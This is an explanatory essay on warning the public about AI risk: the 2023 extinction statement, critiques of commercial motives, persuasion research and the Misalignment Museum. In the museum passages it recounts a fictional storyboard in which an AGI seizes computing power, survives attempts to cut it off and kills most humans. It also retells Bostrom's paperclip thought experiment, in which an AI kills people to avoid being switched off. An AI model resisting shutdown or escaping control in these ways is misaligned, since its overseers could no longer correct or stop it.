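# Exhibitions, demonstrations and public talks about AI risk

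## What it means to warn the public about AI

Since about 2015, researchers, campaigners, artists and AI companies have tried to warn people outside the field that artificial intelligence could do serious harm. They have built exhibitions, staged demonstrations, given lectures and collected signatures. Their audiences are mostly people with no professional training in AI, a group that includes most lawmakers, officials and journalists. People disagree about how alarming the warnings should be, since a more alarming message may change more minds but make the speaker less credible. They also disagree about the role of money, because some of the best-known warnings come from companies that sell the technology, and audiences may trust a warning less if they think the speaker profits from it.

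### The harms

A risk message is any statement, exhibit, demonstration or talk meant to tell an audience that AI could cause harm. Some risk messages concern misuse, such as using AI to write malware or plan a biological weapon. Others concern harms already under way, such as biased answers and fraud (which is also a form of misuse). A third group concerns AI systems that escape human control, with human extinction as the worst case.

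The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, commissioned by governments and written by more than 100 independent experts, groups AI risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include job losses and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. In public debate, people usually distinguish instead between harms that already happen and harms that might.

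The Report defines loss of control, the part that outsiders find strangest, as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need abilities that could defeat human oversight and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do damage. Anyone who doubts one of these three conditions can doubt the whole scenario, and experts disagree widely. Some consider extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

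Using evidence published before December 2025, the Report judged that the AI systems of that time could not cause such a loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, used safety tests, expert judgements and incident records up to August 2026, and concluded that real-world pressure from the risks of the most advanced AI was rising. The most extreme risk is usually called existential risk, which is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

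How an audience can judge a warning about AI depends on the kind of harm. People can check a warning about AI scams against the news or a relative's experience. Support for a warning about extinction comes instead from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument, which most listeners can't assess, so they have to judge the speaker. Source credibility, or how expert and honest an audience thinks a speaker is, therefore matters most for the warnings that sound least believable.

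### Forms, speakers and aims

Messages about AI risk reach the public in four main forms. An exhibition puts objects, text or artworks in a room for visitors to walk around, as at the Misalignment Museum in San Francisco. In a live demonstration, someone shows an audience an AI system doing something harmful or deceptive in controlled conditions. The forms can overlap, as in a 2025 exhibition for the US Congress that was also a live demonstration. A public talk is a lecture, debate or panel, such as one held at Harvard University. An advocacy campaign is an organised push for a decision. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models.

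The speakers are academics, nonprofits, artists and curators, and AI companies and their staff. People move between these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Warnings from staff can also run against their employer's interest. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic demanded "a right to warn" the public, as Barrabi (2024) reported in the *New York Post*. In their open letter, they included extinction among the possible harms and accused AI companies of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

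What counts as success depends on the speaker's goal. Attention means that people came, read or clicked. Understanding means that they can explain the risk correctly afterwards, and belief means that they think the risk is real or likely. Trust is their judgement of the speaker. Policy support means agreeing that a government should do something, and action means doing something oneself, such as writing to a representative or drafting a bill. Persuasion is a change in belief, concern or policy support that a message causes, whether or not the message is accurate. People may understand an accurate message without being persuaded by it.

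A warning can succeed on one of these and fail on another. A contributor to Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, argued in *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* that founders of AI companies had repeatedly told the public their product could replace people, or do worse, and then seemed baffled when people believed them. On this account, the public believed the founders' warnings and liked the founders less for them. This is one commentator's reading of the public mood, but it is plausible enough, because someone who accepts that a product might end the world has a good reason to dislike whoever is building it.

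### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

In a 22-word statement published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said that the world should treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no explanation of how extinction might happen and no proposal for preventing it.

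The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* opened with a preamble explaining that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each worried expert would know about the others. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that many people in AI privately held such fears while the field imagined there were only a handful of "doomers". The statement was meant to draw attention and change what people believed about expert opinion, and it did not seek support for any particular policy.

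More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The centre first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, both signed. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed philosophers, climate scientists, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Neither LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, nor any of Meta's other leaders had signed. Two months earlier, the pause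 letter had attracted few signatures from the leading companies.

Hendrycks wanted a short statement to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and thought that a menu of 30 proposals would dilute the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that the same brevity made company heads willing to sign, because the sentence played up the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. Both explanations can be true. A sentence that almost anyone can sign will collect an impressive list of names, but each name tells a reader less because signing involves so little commitment.

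The company executives who signed knew the most advanced systems from the inside, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also had a large financial stake in those systems. Altman's written testimony to the US Senate (2023) mentions a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft that January, though it also describes the limits on profit and the nonprofit control under which OpenAI then operated. Perceived commercial interest, meaning an audience's belief that the speaker gains money or market position from the message, was an issue on the day the statement was published. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported the warning along with a technology writer's complaint that the centre's funding was opaque, and cited a March column in which Brian Merchant had argued that apocalyptic talk served Altman's marketing. In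 Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

Critics made two different charges. One was that the warning served as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The other was regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The background to the second charge was Altman's proposal to a Senate subcommittee, two weeks before the statement, that AI models should face licensing and testing requirements before release, as DW reported at the time. A large firm can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a small one. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that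 the industry leaders who had signed were proposing rules that would entrench their own power, and that the public should be wary of people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. As a test of sincerity, they added that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

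OpenAI's leaders had published a partial answer to both points eight days before the statement. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful future systems, and said that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build anything below a high threshold without licences or audits. Such rules would apply to OpenAI before they applied to a start-up. They also argued that halting development would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail, because more and more groups were building the technology at ever lower cost. However, they described the risks of the systems then on sale as comparable to those of other internet technologies, and saw a need for special rules only for future products. This position is coherent, and it also suits OpenAI's commercial interest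 in selling its current products.

Three weeks after the statement, newly released documents supported the suspicion. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used freedom of information requests to show that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high risk" class in the EU's AI Act, which carries strict legal duties. By the time the article appeared, Altman had spent a month telling sold-out audiences around the world that AI needed global regulation. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The lobbying is consistent with what the company's leaders had written about current systems, so it does not prove that they were insincere about future ones. But people who had heard only the speeches would have had little reason to distinguish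 between current and future systems.

Commercial interest also does not determine what a company will say. Meta was building AI too, but its leaders did not sign the statement. These objections all came from journalists, researchers and campaigners. Press coverage cannot show how ordinary readers took the statement, or whether the company names made them believe it more or less.

### What each kind of evidence can show

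Much of what we know about exhibitions, demonstrations and campaigns comes from press reports, official documents, attendance figures and the organisers' own accounts. These sources can establish who said what to whom and what happened next. Sometimes they also support a causal claim, as when a legislator drafts a bill after a demonstration and names the demonstration as the reason. That evidence doesn't show how the demonstration affected anyone else who attended. The British government's evaluation guidance, in *Magenta Book Annex A*, says that methods that trace causes through individual cases can attribute an effect to a programme, but that none of them gives a precise estimate of its size.

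A before-and-after survey puts the same questions to the same people before and after an event, with no comparison group. It costs little and yields a number, but opinions can shift for reasons other than the event. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* describes a "history" threat, in which something else that happens between the two measurements causes the change. People may also change without any intervention. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before receiving any treatment. Wuensch (2022) notes that Campbell and Stanley, whose 1963 book shaped much of this field, labelled the design "pre-experimental".

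The history threat is small for a one-hour talk, since little else can happen in an hour to change people's views. It is harder to avoid a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they sense what the questioner hopes to hear. People who have just heard a lecture on the dangers of AI know which answers the lecturer wants. Those who chose to attend may also differ from those who stayed at home, so even a real shift in their views may not carry over to the public.

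A randomized experiment deals with the problem of outside causes by letting chance decide who receives the message. Systematic differences between the groups then become unlikely, so researchers can confidently credit a difference in outcomes to the message, as the UK Treasury's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* puts it for public policy. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 40 people in 100 worry about AI before a talk and 55 in 100 worry afterwards, an apparent gain of 15. Suppose also that a second group, which chance assigned to a talk on gardening, goes from 40 to 50 over the same period because of a frightening news story. The effect of the AI talk is then

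(55 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 5

people in 100, a third of what the before-and-after survey suggested. The price of this clarity is usually realism. Experimenters often show a short text or video to paid participants online and question them minutes later, which is some distance from an evening in a museum or a year of campaigning. Random assignment does not remove demand effects either, because participants who read a warning can still guess its purpose.

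With a good sample, an opinion poll gives the best available picture of how common a belief is at one moment, including among people who would never attend a talk on AI. It cannot identify what produced the belief. The press release for the 2023 statement cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, and presented this as "growing public sentiment". To show growth, the centre would have needed answers to the same question from two dates. To credit any growth to warnings like its own, it would also have needed to rule out other influences in between, including whatever else Americans had heard about AI and six months of using ChatGPT.

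## What theories of persuasion predict about warnings and the people who give them

Psychologists were running controlled experiments on persuasion decades before anyone campaigned about AI. Some studied how an audience's opinion of a speaker changes the effect of the speaker's words. Others studied whether frightening people makes them act or stop listening. Most of this work concerned health, local politics or products, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. Researchers have only recently begun similar experiments on AI messages, but the older theories give reasons to expect a trade-off between alarming an audience and keeping its trust, and they help to show when that trade-off should be severe.

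### Expertise and honesty

Source credibility combines expertise and honesty because a listener needs to believe that the speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history class a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Different students read the same article with different names at the end. The article on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic-powered submarine ended with the name of either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*.

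The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, held before the reading, straight after it and four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss measured persuasion as the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position minus the share in which it moved away. Straight after the reading, this was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The distrusted sources persuaded less even though students learned about equally well from both, answering 84.0% of factual quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones.

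The effect varied a lot by topic. For the submarines, it was 36% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, but with about 30 readers in each group, the gap was a single reader. Hovland and Weiss also had no neutral source for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a trusted name makes a message more persuasive or a distrusted one makes it less so.

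Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen, leaving net changes since the start of about 12% and 14% respectively. Psychologists call the delayed gain for distrusted sources the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss thought that readers remembered some of the content but gradually stopped connecting it with its source. If so, a warning from a distrusted speaker could persuade people later, after they have forgotten where they heard it. But Hovland and Weiss expected no such gain when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. This exception may well apply to the heads of the best-known AI companies.

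Later studies supported the basic finding, with qualifications. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of evidence and concluded that more credible sources generally persuade more, but that credibility can be a liability under certain conditions. Pornpitakpan grouped the factors that change its effect by source, message, channel, receiver and "destination", and found that researchers had concentrated on messages and receivers.

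The effect of a speaker's credibility may depend on what the audience already thinks. In two experiments, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or no different, and their results pointed to the listener's initial opinion as an important reason. They suggested that people are persuaded by their own thoughts while they listen. Someone who already agrees may work harder to think of supporting arguments when the advocate seems weak, and may leave that work to an expert when one is available. If this carries over to AI, a famous scientist's warning should do more to persuade people who doubt the danger than people who are already worried.

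### Arguing against one's own interest

A speaker with a poor reputation can still persuade by arguing for something that would hurt them. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this in 1966 with a criminal and a respected public official, each of whom argued for stronger or weaker law enforcement. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker enforcement, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger enforcement (recounted in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*).

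The usual explanation is that listeners ask why a speaker is making a statement. If self-interest explains the statement well enough, they have less reason to think the facts do. If the statement goes against the speaker's interests, the facts become the most likely explanation. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken refined this in 1978 by distinguishing two reasons for doubting a speaker. A "knowledge bias" means that the speaker's background has given them a distorted picture of the facts. A "reporting bias" means that the speaker is unwilling to give an accurate account, for example because the audience would dislike it.

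*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), a master's thesis by one of the three researchers, describes their experiment. Participants read about a small western town whose main industry threatened to pollute a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers told some participants that he had earlier ties to industry or to environmental groups. They also varied whether his audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. Participants could therefore find the same speech expected or surprising.

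When the lawyer had environmental ties, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had biased his view of the facts, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer with industrial ties did. When he spoke to environmentalists, participants suspected he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear. They judged him insincere, and he persuaded them less than when he said the same thing to company workers. Either bias made the speech less convincing, but only the second, the reporting bias, made him seem less honest.

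More recent work supports distinguishing bias from dishonesty. In a study reported by Courthouse News, the psychologist Laura Wallace and colleagues had 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers deciding where to send help. One worker, Roger, recommended a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own*, participants who learned that Roger had worked in Rutu before still considered him trustworthy, expert and likable, but they also considered him biased and gave his recommendation less weight.

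Saying something unexpected may help a speaker more than saying the expected thing hurts. Wood lists several studies in which speakers who said something unexpected were more persuasive, but notes that the predicted effects did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

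A listener may suspect an AI safety campaigner of a knowledge bias, because someone who spends years among people worried about extinction may sincerely misjudge how likely it is. The listener may suspect a company head of the same bias, and also of a reporting bias if they think the speaker stands to make money from the message. A carmaker that calls its own cars dangerous is plainly arguing against its interest, but it is harder to say whether an AI company gains or loses money by warning about its technology. When an AI company's chief executive says that the technology could end the world, listeners who expect such talk to frighten off customers and bring in regulators should find it unusually believable. Listeners who agree with critics of the 2023 extinction statement that such talk advertises the product should discount it. The theory doesn't predict which reaction will be more common,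 because that depends on what people believe about the business.

How much people discount a speaker who has a motive also depends on whether they like the conclusion. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective*, participants who knew that an economist had an ulterior motive trusted the economist more if they shared the economist's opinion. Participants who could see that a salesperson wanted to sell them a Lenovo laptop trusted the pitch more if they already liked Lenovo laptops. Complaints about the motives of AI companies are therefore likely to come mostly from people who already doubted the danger, so such a complaint is weak evidence that the motive caused the doubt.

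### How much a suspected motive should matter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how large the discount ought to be for a listener who reasons consistently. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance that some AI danger is serious. The listener also thinks that a firm would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were serious and 0.3 if it were not. The firm then warns. Out of 1,000 imagined cases, the danger is serious in 100, and the firm warns in 90 of them. It is not serious in the other 900, and the firm warns in 270 of those. The danger is therefore serious in 90 of the 360 cases with a warning:

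(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI danger is serious. The listener also thinks a firm would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were serious and 0.3 if there were little to worry about. A warning from the firm then raises the listener's belief from 10% to 25%. If the listener thinks warnings help the firm's sales, they would expect it to warn often even when there is little to worry about. The 0.3 might then become 0.8, and the same warning would raise belief only to 11%. Someone who has to give up something to warn, perhaps a job, would seldom do it. If the probabilities for that speaker are 0.3 for a serious danger and 0.05 otherwise, the warning raises belief to 40%.

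| What the listener thinks of the speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has little reason to exaggerate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Profits from warnings | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |

Only the ratio between the two chances affects the result. It is 3 for the speaker with little reason to exaggerate, about 1.1 for the one who profits from warning and 6 for the one who loses by it. The last speaker's warning is the most informative, even though that speaker would usually keep quiet about a serious danger. For the same reason, the speaker's silence is only weak reassurance and would lower the listener's belief from 10% to about 8%.

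A suspected motive makes a warning weak evidence of danger, but not evidence against it. If the firm is even slightly more likely to warn when the danger is serious, a listener who thought there was a 10% chance of serious danger before the warning should not think it less likely afterwards. Even if AI companies profit from talk of extinction, that is no reason to think extinction unlikely.

Many weak warnings can add up to a strong one if each speaker decides independently whether to warn. Two warnings from speakers with little reason to exaggerate would raise belief to 50%, and three to 75%. It would take ten warnings from speakers who profit from warning to raise belief to 26%, about the same level as after one warning from a disinterested speaker.

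In practice, speakers with the same motive do not decide independently, which makes their warnings even weaker evidence. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that warnings increase sales. If they do, every firm will warn regardless of the danger. If they do not, each firm decides separately, with the original 0.9 chance of warning if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. One warning then raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 14%, and three raise it to 16%, but ten raise it to only 13%. This is because the listener would expect every firm to warn if warnings increased sales, and after ten warnings in a row is 97% sure that they do.

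A speaker with a different motive adds much more. If a firm that profits from warning has raised belief to 11%, a warning from someone who loses by giving it raises belief to 43%, provided the second speaker has not copied the first. This is a reason to look at the variety of names on an open letter before counting them. On the extinction statement, the signature of a professor with no financial interest should count for more than that of another executive. But professors who have all read the same arguments can share a knowledge bias, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

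All these numbers are invented, and few listeners could put figures on their suspicions. Real people also may not update this way. Some will dismiss a warning because they dislike the person giving it, and others will be impressed by repetition alone.

### Fear, and what people can do about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to change minds or behavior by describing a threat. Early researchers disagreed about whether more fear always persuades more or whether too much makes people turn away, and experiments seemed to support both views. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain these conflicting results. She applied it to environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

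In Witte's model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Witte's example is radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials announced that some 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but the public barely responded because people didn't think they were in much danger.

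If the threat seems serious, people then judge what they can do about it. They consider whether the recommended action would work, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether they could carry it out, which she calls self-efficacy. If the message contains no advice, they rely on what they already believe.

The size of a threat determines how strongly people react to a warning, and their sense of efficacy determines what form the reaction takes. People who think they can avert the danger try to control it. They change their attitudes, form plans and may act on them, like someone who hears about skin cancer and buys sunscreen. People who think they can do nothing control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

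In Witte's model, the critical point is the level at which the threat begins to outweigh people's sense of efficacy. If efficacy is high, people never reach that point and more alarm brings more acceptance, whereas if it is low, they reach it at once. In between, a stronger warning helps up to the critical point and then abruptly backfires. The model thus predicts that a warning can damage the speaker's reputation as well as the message, since frightened people with no remedy may come to see even an honest, expert speaker as a manipulator.

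This theory makes extinction from AI look like a hard risk to warn people about effectively. Witte drew on the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that people dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, and regard hazards as "unknown" when they are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Radioactive waste, reactor accidents and DNA technology scored high on both counts, and Witte matched this group with high threat and low efficacy. An AI catastrophe shares most of these features. The extinction statement of May 2023 gave no remedy for the threat it described, so by Witte's account, it should have frightened people but done little to make them act, though action was not its organisers' main aim.

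Witte also cited a French poll taken near the nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux while European authorities were reassuring people after the Chernobyl accident. Only 11% of respondents wanted information on the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity. On this evidence, people living with a frightening technology want to hear more about precautions than about the likelihood of an accident.

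But Witte's model fits some dangers better than others. She developed it with examples such as sunscreen and condoms, where one person can act effectively. She later counted angry protest by people living beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial. That seems wrong for a danger that only governments or companies can reduce, because protest may be the most practical step open to an ordinary person. Some AI campaigners would regard it as a success. For AI, efficacy has to include the belief that collective action works and that one more participant would make a difference.

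The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. It covered 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total, and compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal with those of a comparison group. The average effect was modest but real, at d = 0.29, which means the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

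Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they included statements about efficacy, when they described the danger as both severe and likely to affect the audience, and when they recommended a single action, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting habit. They also worked better in audiences with more women. Mentioning death did not make the predicted difference. The researchers found no support for the idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones, and only partial support for the idea that they do better.

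They also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages without efficacy statements were less effective, but on average they did not backfire either. This counts against the stronger reading of Witte's model, in which a warning without a remedy does harm. It does not quite refute that reading, because a message can lack an efficacy statement even when its readers know of a remedy. People who read a frightening message about breast cancer may already know about screening, while people who read about human extinction know of far fewer remedies. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people felt, so most of the evidence concerns how frightening the messages were designed to be.

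*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a continuing dispute among psychologists over whether fear appeals work. Opponents hold that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as working. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, reported generally favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and the search for information, but only one of the studies measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

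Climate change is a closer comparison for AI than vaccination is, since no individual can stop climate change or AI. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, ran two studies of how people responded to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally did little to make people feel personally engaged with the issue. The most engaging images were unthreatening and connected with everyday concerns.

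This conflicts with the meta-analysis less than it seems to, because the studies measured different things. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole asked whether people felt involved in a large and distant problem, while most research on fear appeals asks whether people have moved towards a recommended attitude or action. A picture of a disaster could make someone more likely to call climate change serious in a questionnaire but less likely to feel that it involves them. Applied to AI, the two sets of findings suggest that frightening messages will raise concern fairly reliably, but that turning concern into action will require a believable account of what can be done. This prediction comes from research on other subjects, so the experiments on AI messages are a better test of it.

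### Persuading people now or keeping their trust

A speaker who plans to address the same audience again has to consider how the first message will affect the response to the next. Suppose a campaigner plans two messages and can choose how alarming to make them. A strong first message moves opinion by 12 percentage points. The second moves it another 12 if the first holds up, but 2 points the other way if critics or events discredit the first, because people then lean away from whatever the campaigner says. A moderate message moves opinion by 8 points each time and has no risk of being discredited.

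The moderate approach gains 16 points in total. If p is the chance that something discredits the strong message, the average gain from the strong approach is

12 + 12(1 − p) − 2p = 24 − 14p

This is more than 16 only when p, the chance of being discredited, is below 4/7, or about 57%. On these numbers, the strong message is the better choice even if it has an even chance of being discredited. That may seem to favor alarmism too much. The reason is that the campaigner gains the first 12 points either way and loses only 2 if discredited. If the loss were 12 points, the strong message would be better only when p was below a third.

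The limit also depends on the number of later messages. Suppose that a discredited campaigner stays discredited, and that every later message has the same effect as the second. The limit then falls from 4/7 with one later message to 3/7 with two, and approaches 2/7, or about 29%, over a very long campaign. An organisation that hopes to advise governments for decades therefore has more reason to be careful than one trying to win a single vote. This may also explain some of the disagreement among people who worry about AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years has few later messages to save credibility for, and so has more reason to speak strongly now.

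These figures are invented, like those in the Bayesian example, and the simplifications matter. The campaigner has to guess p, and people who are sure of their cause will tend to guess low. A moderate message can fail too. The strong message may not even move more people, since there is little support for the idea that the most frightening version works best. And if the date one group forecast for a disaster passes without one, journalists and officials may become warier of everyone who warns about AI, including people who never made the forecast. A campaigner who counts only their own losses will therefore take more risks than others in the field would want.

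Above all, the calculation ignores whether the message is true. It counts a false warning that moves 24 points as a better result than an accurate one that moves 16. The chance of being discredited is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a true warning can look foolish for years if the harm comes late, and a false one can survive because nobody knows how to test it. Nobody would be left to see a warning of extinction confirmed. A speaker who uses this sort of calculation to decide how alarming to be is adjusting the warning to what will move people, not to the evidence. That is a reporting bias in Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's sense, and listeners who found out would be right to trust the speaker less.

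## Exhibitions about AI risk and what is known of their effect

Curators of exhibitions about AI risk may say they aren't trying to persuade anyone. Audrey Kim, who founded the best-known one, told CNBC that the goal "isn't actually to dictate an opinion" but to give people a space to reflect on the technology. An exhibition can still change minds, but it works differently from the articles and speeches used in most persuasion experiments. Visitors choose to come, see the works in any order and skip what bores them. They may also be unsure whose opinion they are getting, because one room can hold works by several artists who disagree.

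### The Misalignment Museum

Kim's exhibition, the Misalignment Museum, opened to the public on 9 March 2023 in a small corner building in San Francisco's Mission District, according to AFP's *At San Francisco expo, AI 'sorry' for destroying humanity* (2023). OpenAI's headquarters were about a mile away. In AI safety, "misalignment" means an AI system pursuing goals that differ from what people want. Kim had worked at Google and then at Cruise, a self-driving car company, where she became interested in AI safety.

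A storyboard from 2022 sets out the plot in 19 steps. It opens with an AI apologising for killing most of humankind, then goes back to the people who gave early warnings, the for-profit companies that ignored them and the politicians who acted too slowly. One company unintentionally builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The AGI hacks its way to more computing power and improves itself. People try to cut off its computers, but most of their own infrastructure goes down too, and they suffer while the AGI survives in remote, well-guarded places. It decides that all humans are a threat and sets out to kill them. Once the survivors can no longer threaten it, it becomes clever enough to see that the killing was wrong, improves their lives and founds a museum to apologise.

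The finished show kept this frame. A monitor near the entrance addressed visitors by their appearance, as in "Sorry for killing most of humanity person with smile cap and mustache". Kim put the darker works downstairs and the hopeful ones upstairs, including an interactive version of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* and a piano playing music composed by bacteria (Secret San Francisco, 2023). CNBC mentions works celebrating the "heroes" who warned early. The storyboard also has a step for the companies that ignored them, but press accounts of the rooms say much less about these companies.

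*Paperclip Embrace*, a sculpture of two people hugging, stood downstairs. The artists' collective the Pier Group made it from about 15,000 paper clips. It refers to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, in which people tell a very capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. It kills everyone for these reasons, not out of hatred. The artists gave the figures extra fingers as a joke about the image generators of the time, which often mangled hands.

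Neil Mendoza's *Spambots* was about a more ordinary harm, spam. Mendoza fitted cans of Spam with little arms, each can working four keys of a keyboard, and together they typed a pig-themed version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that a language model had generated. According to the exhibition notes quoted by USA Art News, people increasingly use AI to produce spam. In *The Infinite Conversation*, Giacomo Miceli used AI to make imitations of the film director Werner Herzog and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek talk to each other endlessly. According to the notes for that piece, it had become easy to synthesise a real person's voice, which could damage trust in authoritative sources.

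Visitors could hear the fake Herzog and judge it for themselves, but they couldn't check the paper-clip story in the same way. Showing demonstrable harms alongside a speculative one might have made the speculative one more believable, or it might have made the whole room seem like science fiction. Press reports don't show which happened.

Kim told Mission Local that she thought it "highly unlikely" that an AI would turn her atoms into paper clips, though she saw many other destructive possibilities and worried that AGI might have no "control valve". In theory, listeners give more weight to a speaker who says something unexpected, so Kim's openness about her doubts should gain her some credibility. It could also reassure visitors that the extinction theme is only a fictional device.

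### What a joke or a story can teach

Kim wanted to take a discussion beyond what she called niche intellectual circles on Twitter and give the general public something to see and touch. Comedy helped her reach that public. Passers-by on the opening night stopped to look through the windows, and visitors laughed at the robot vacuum cleaners with brooms attached. The Korea Daily's *Korean-American woman opens museum to explore the dark side of AI* listed CNBC, Fox and BBC News among the outlets that covered the museum. A serious display on AI safety in the same building would probably have attracted less attention.

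People may enjoy a joke but discount its point. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne tested funny messages about social issues in *All Joking Aside* (2007). Participants paid close attention and liked the source, but tended to treat the content as only a joke, irrelevant to their own opinions. The researchers found some evidence of a delayed gain in persuasion, similar to the sleeper effect that Hovland and Weiss had found with distrusted sources. A visitor who leaves the Misalignment Museum amused but unpersuaded might therefore take its message more seriously some weeks later, although neither experiment involved AI or galleries.

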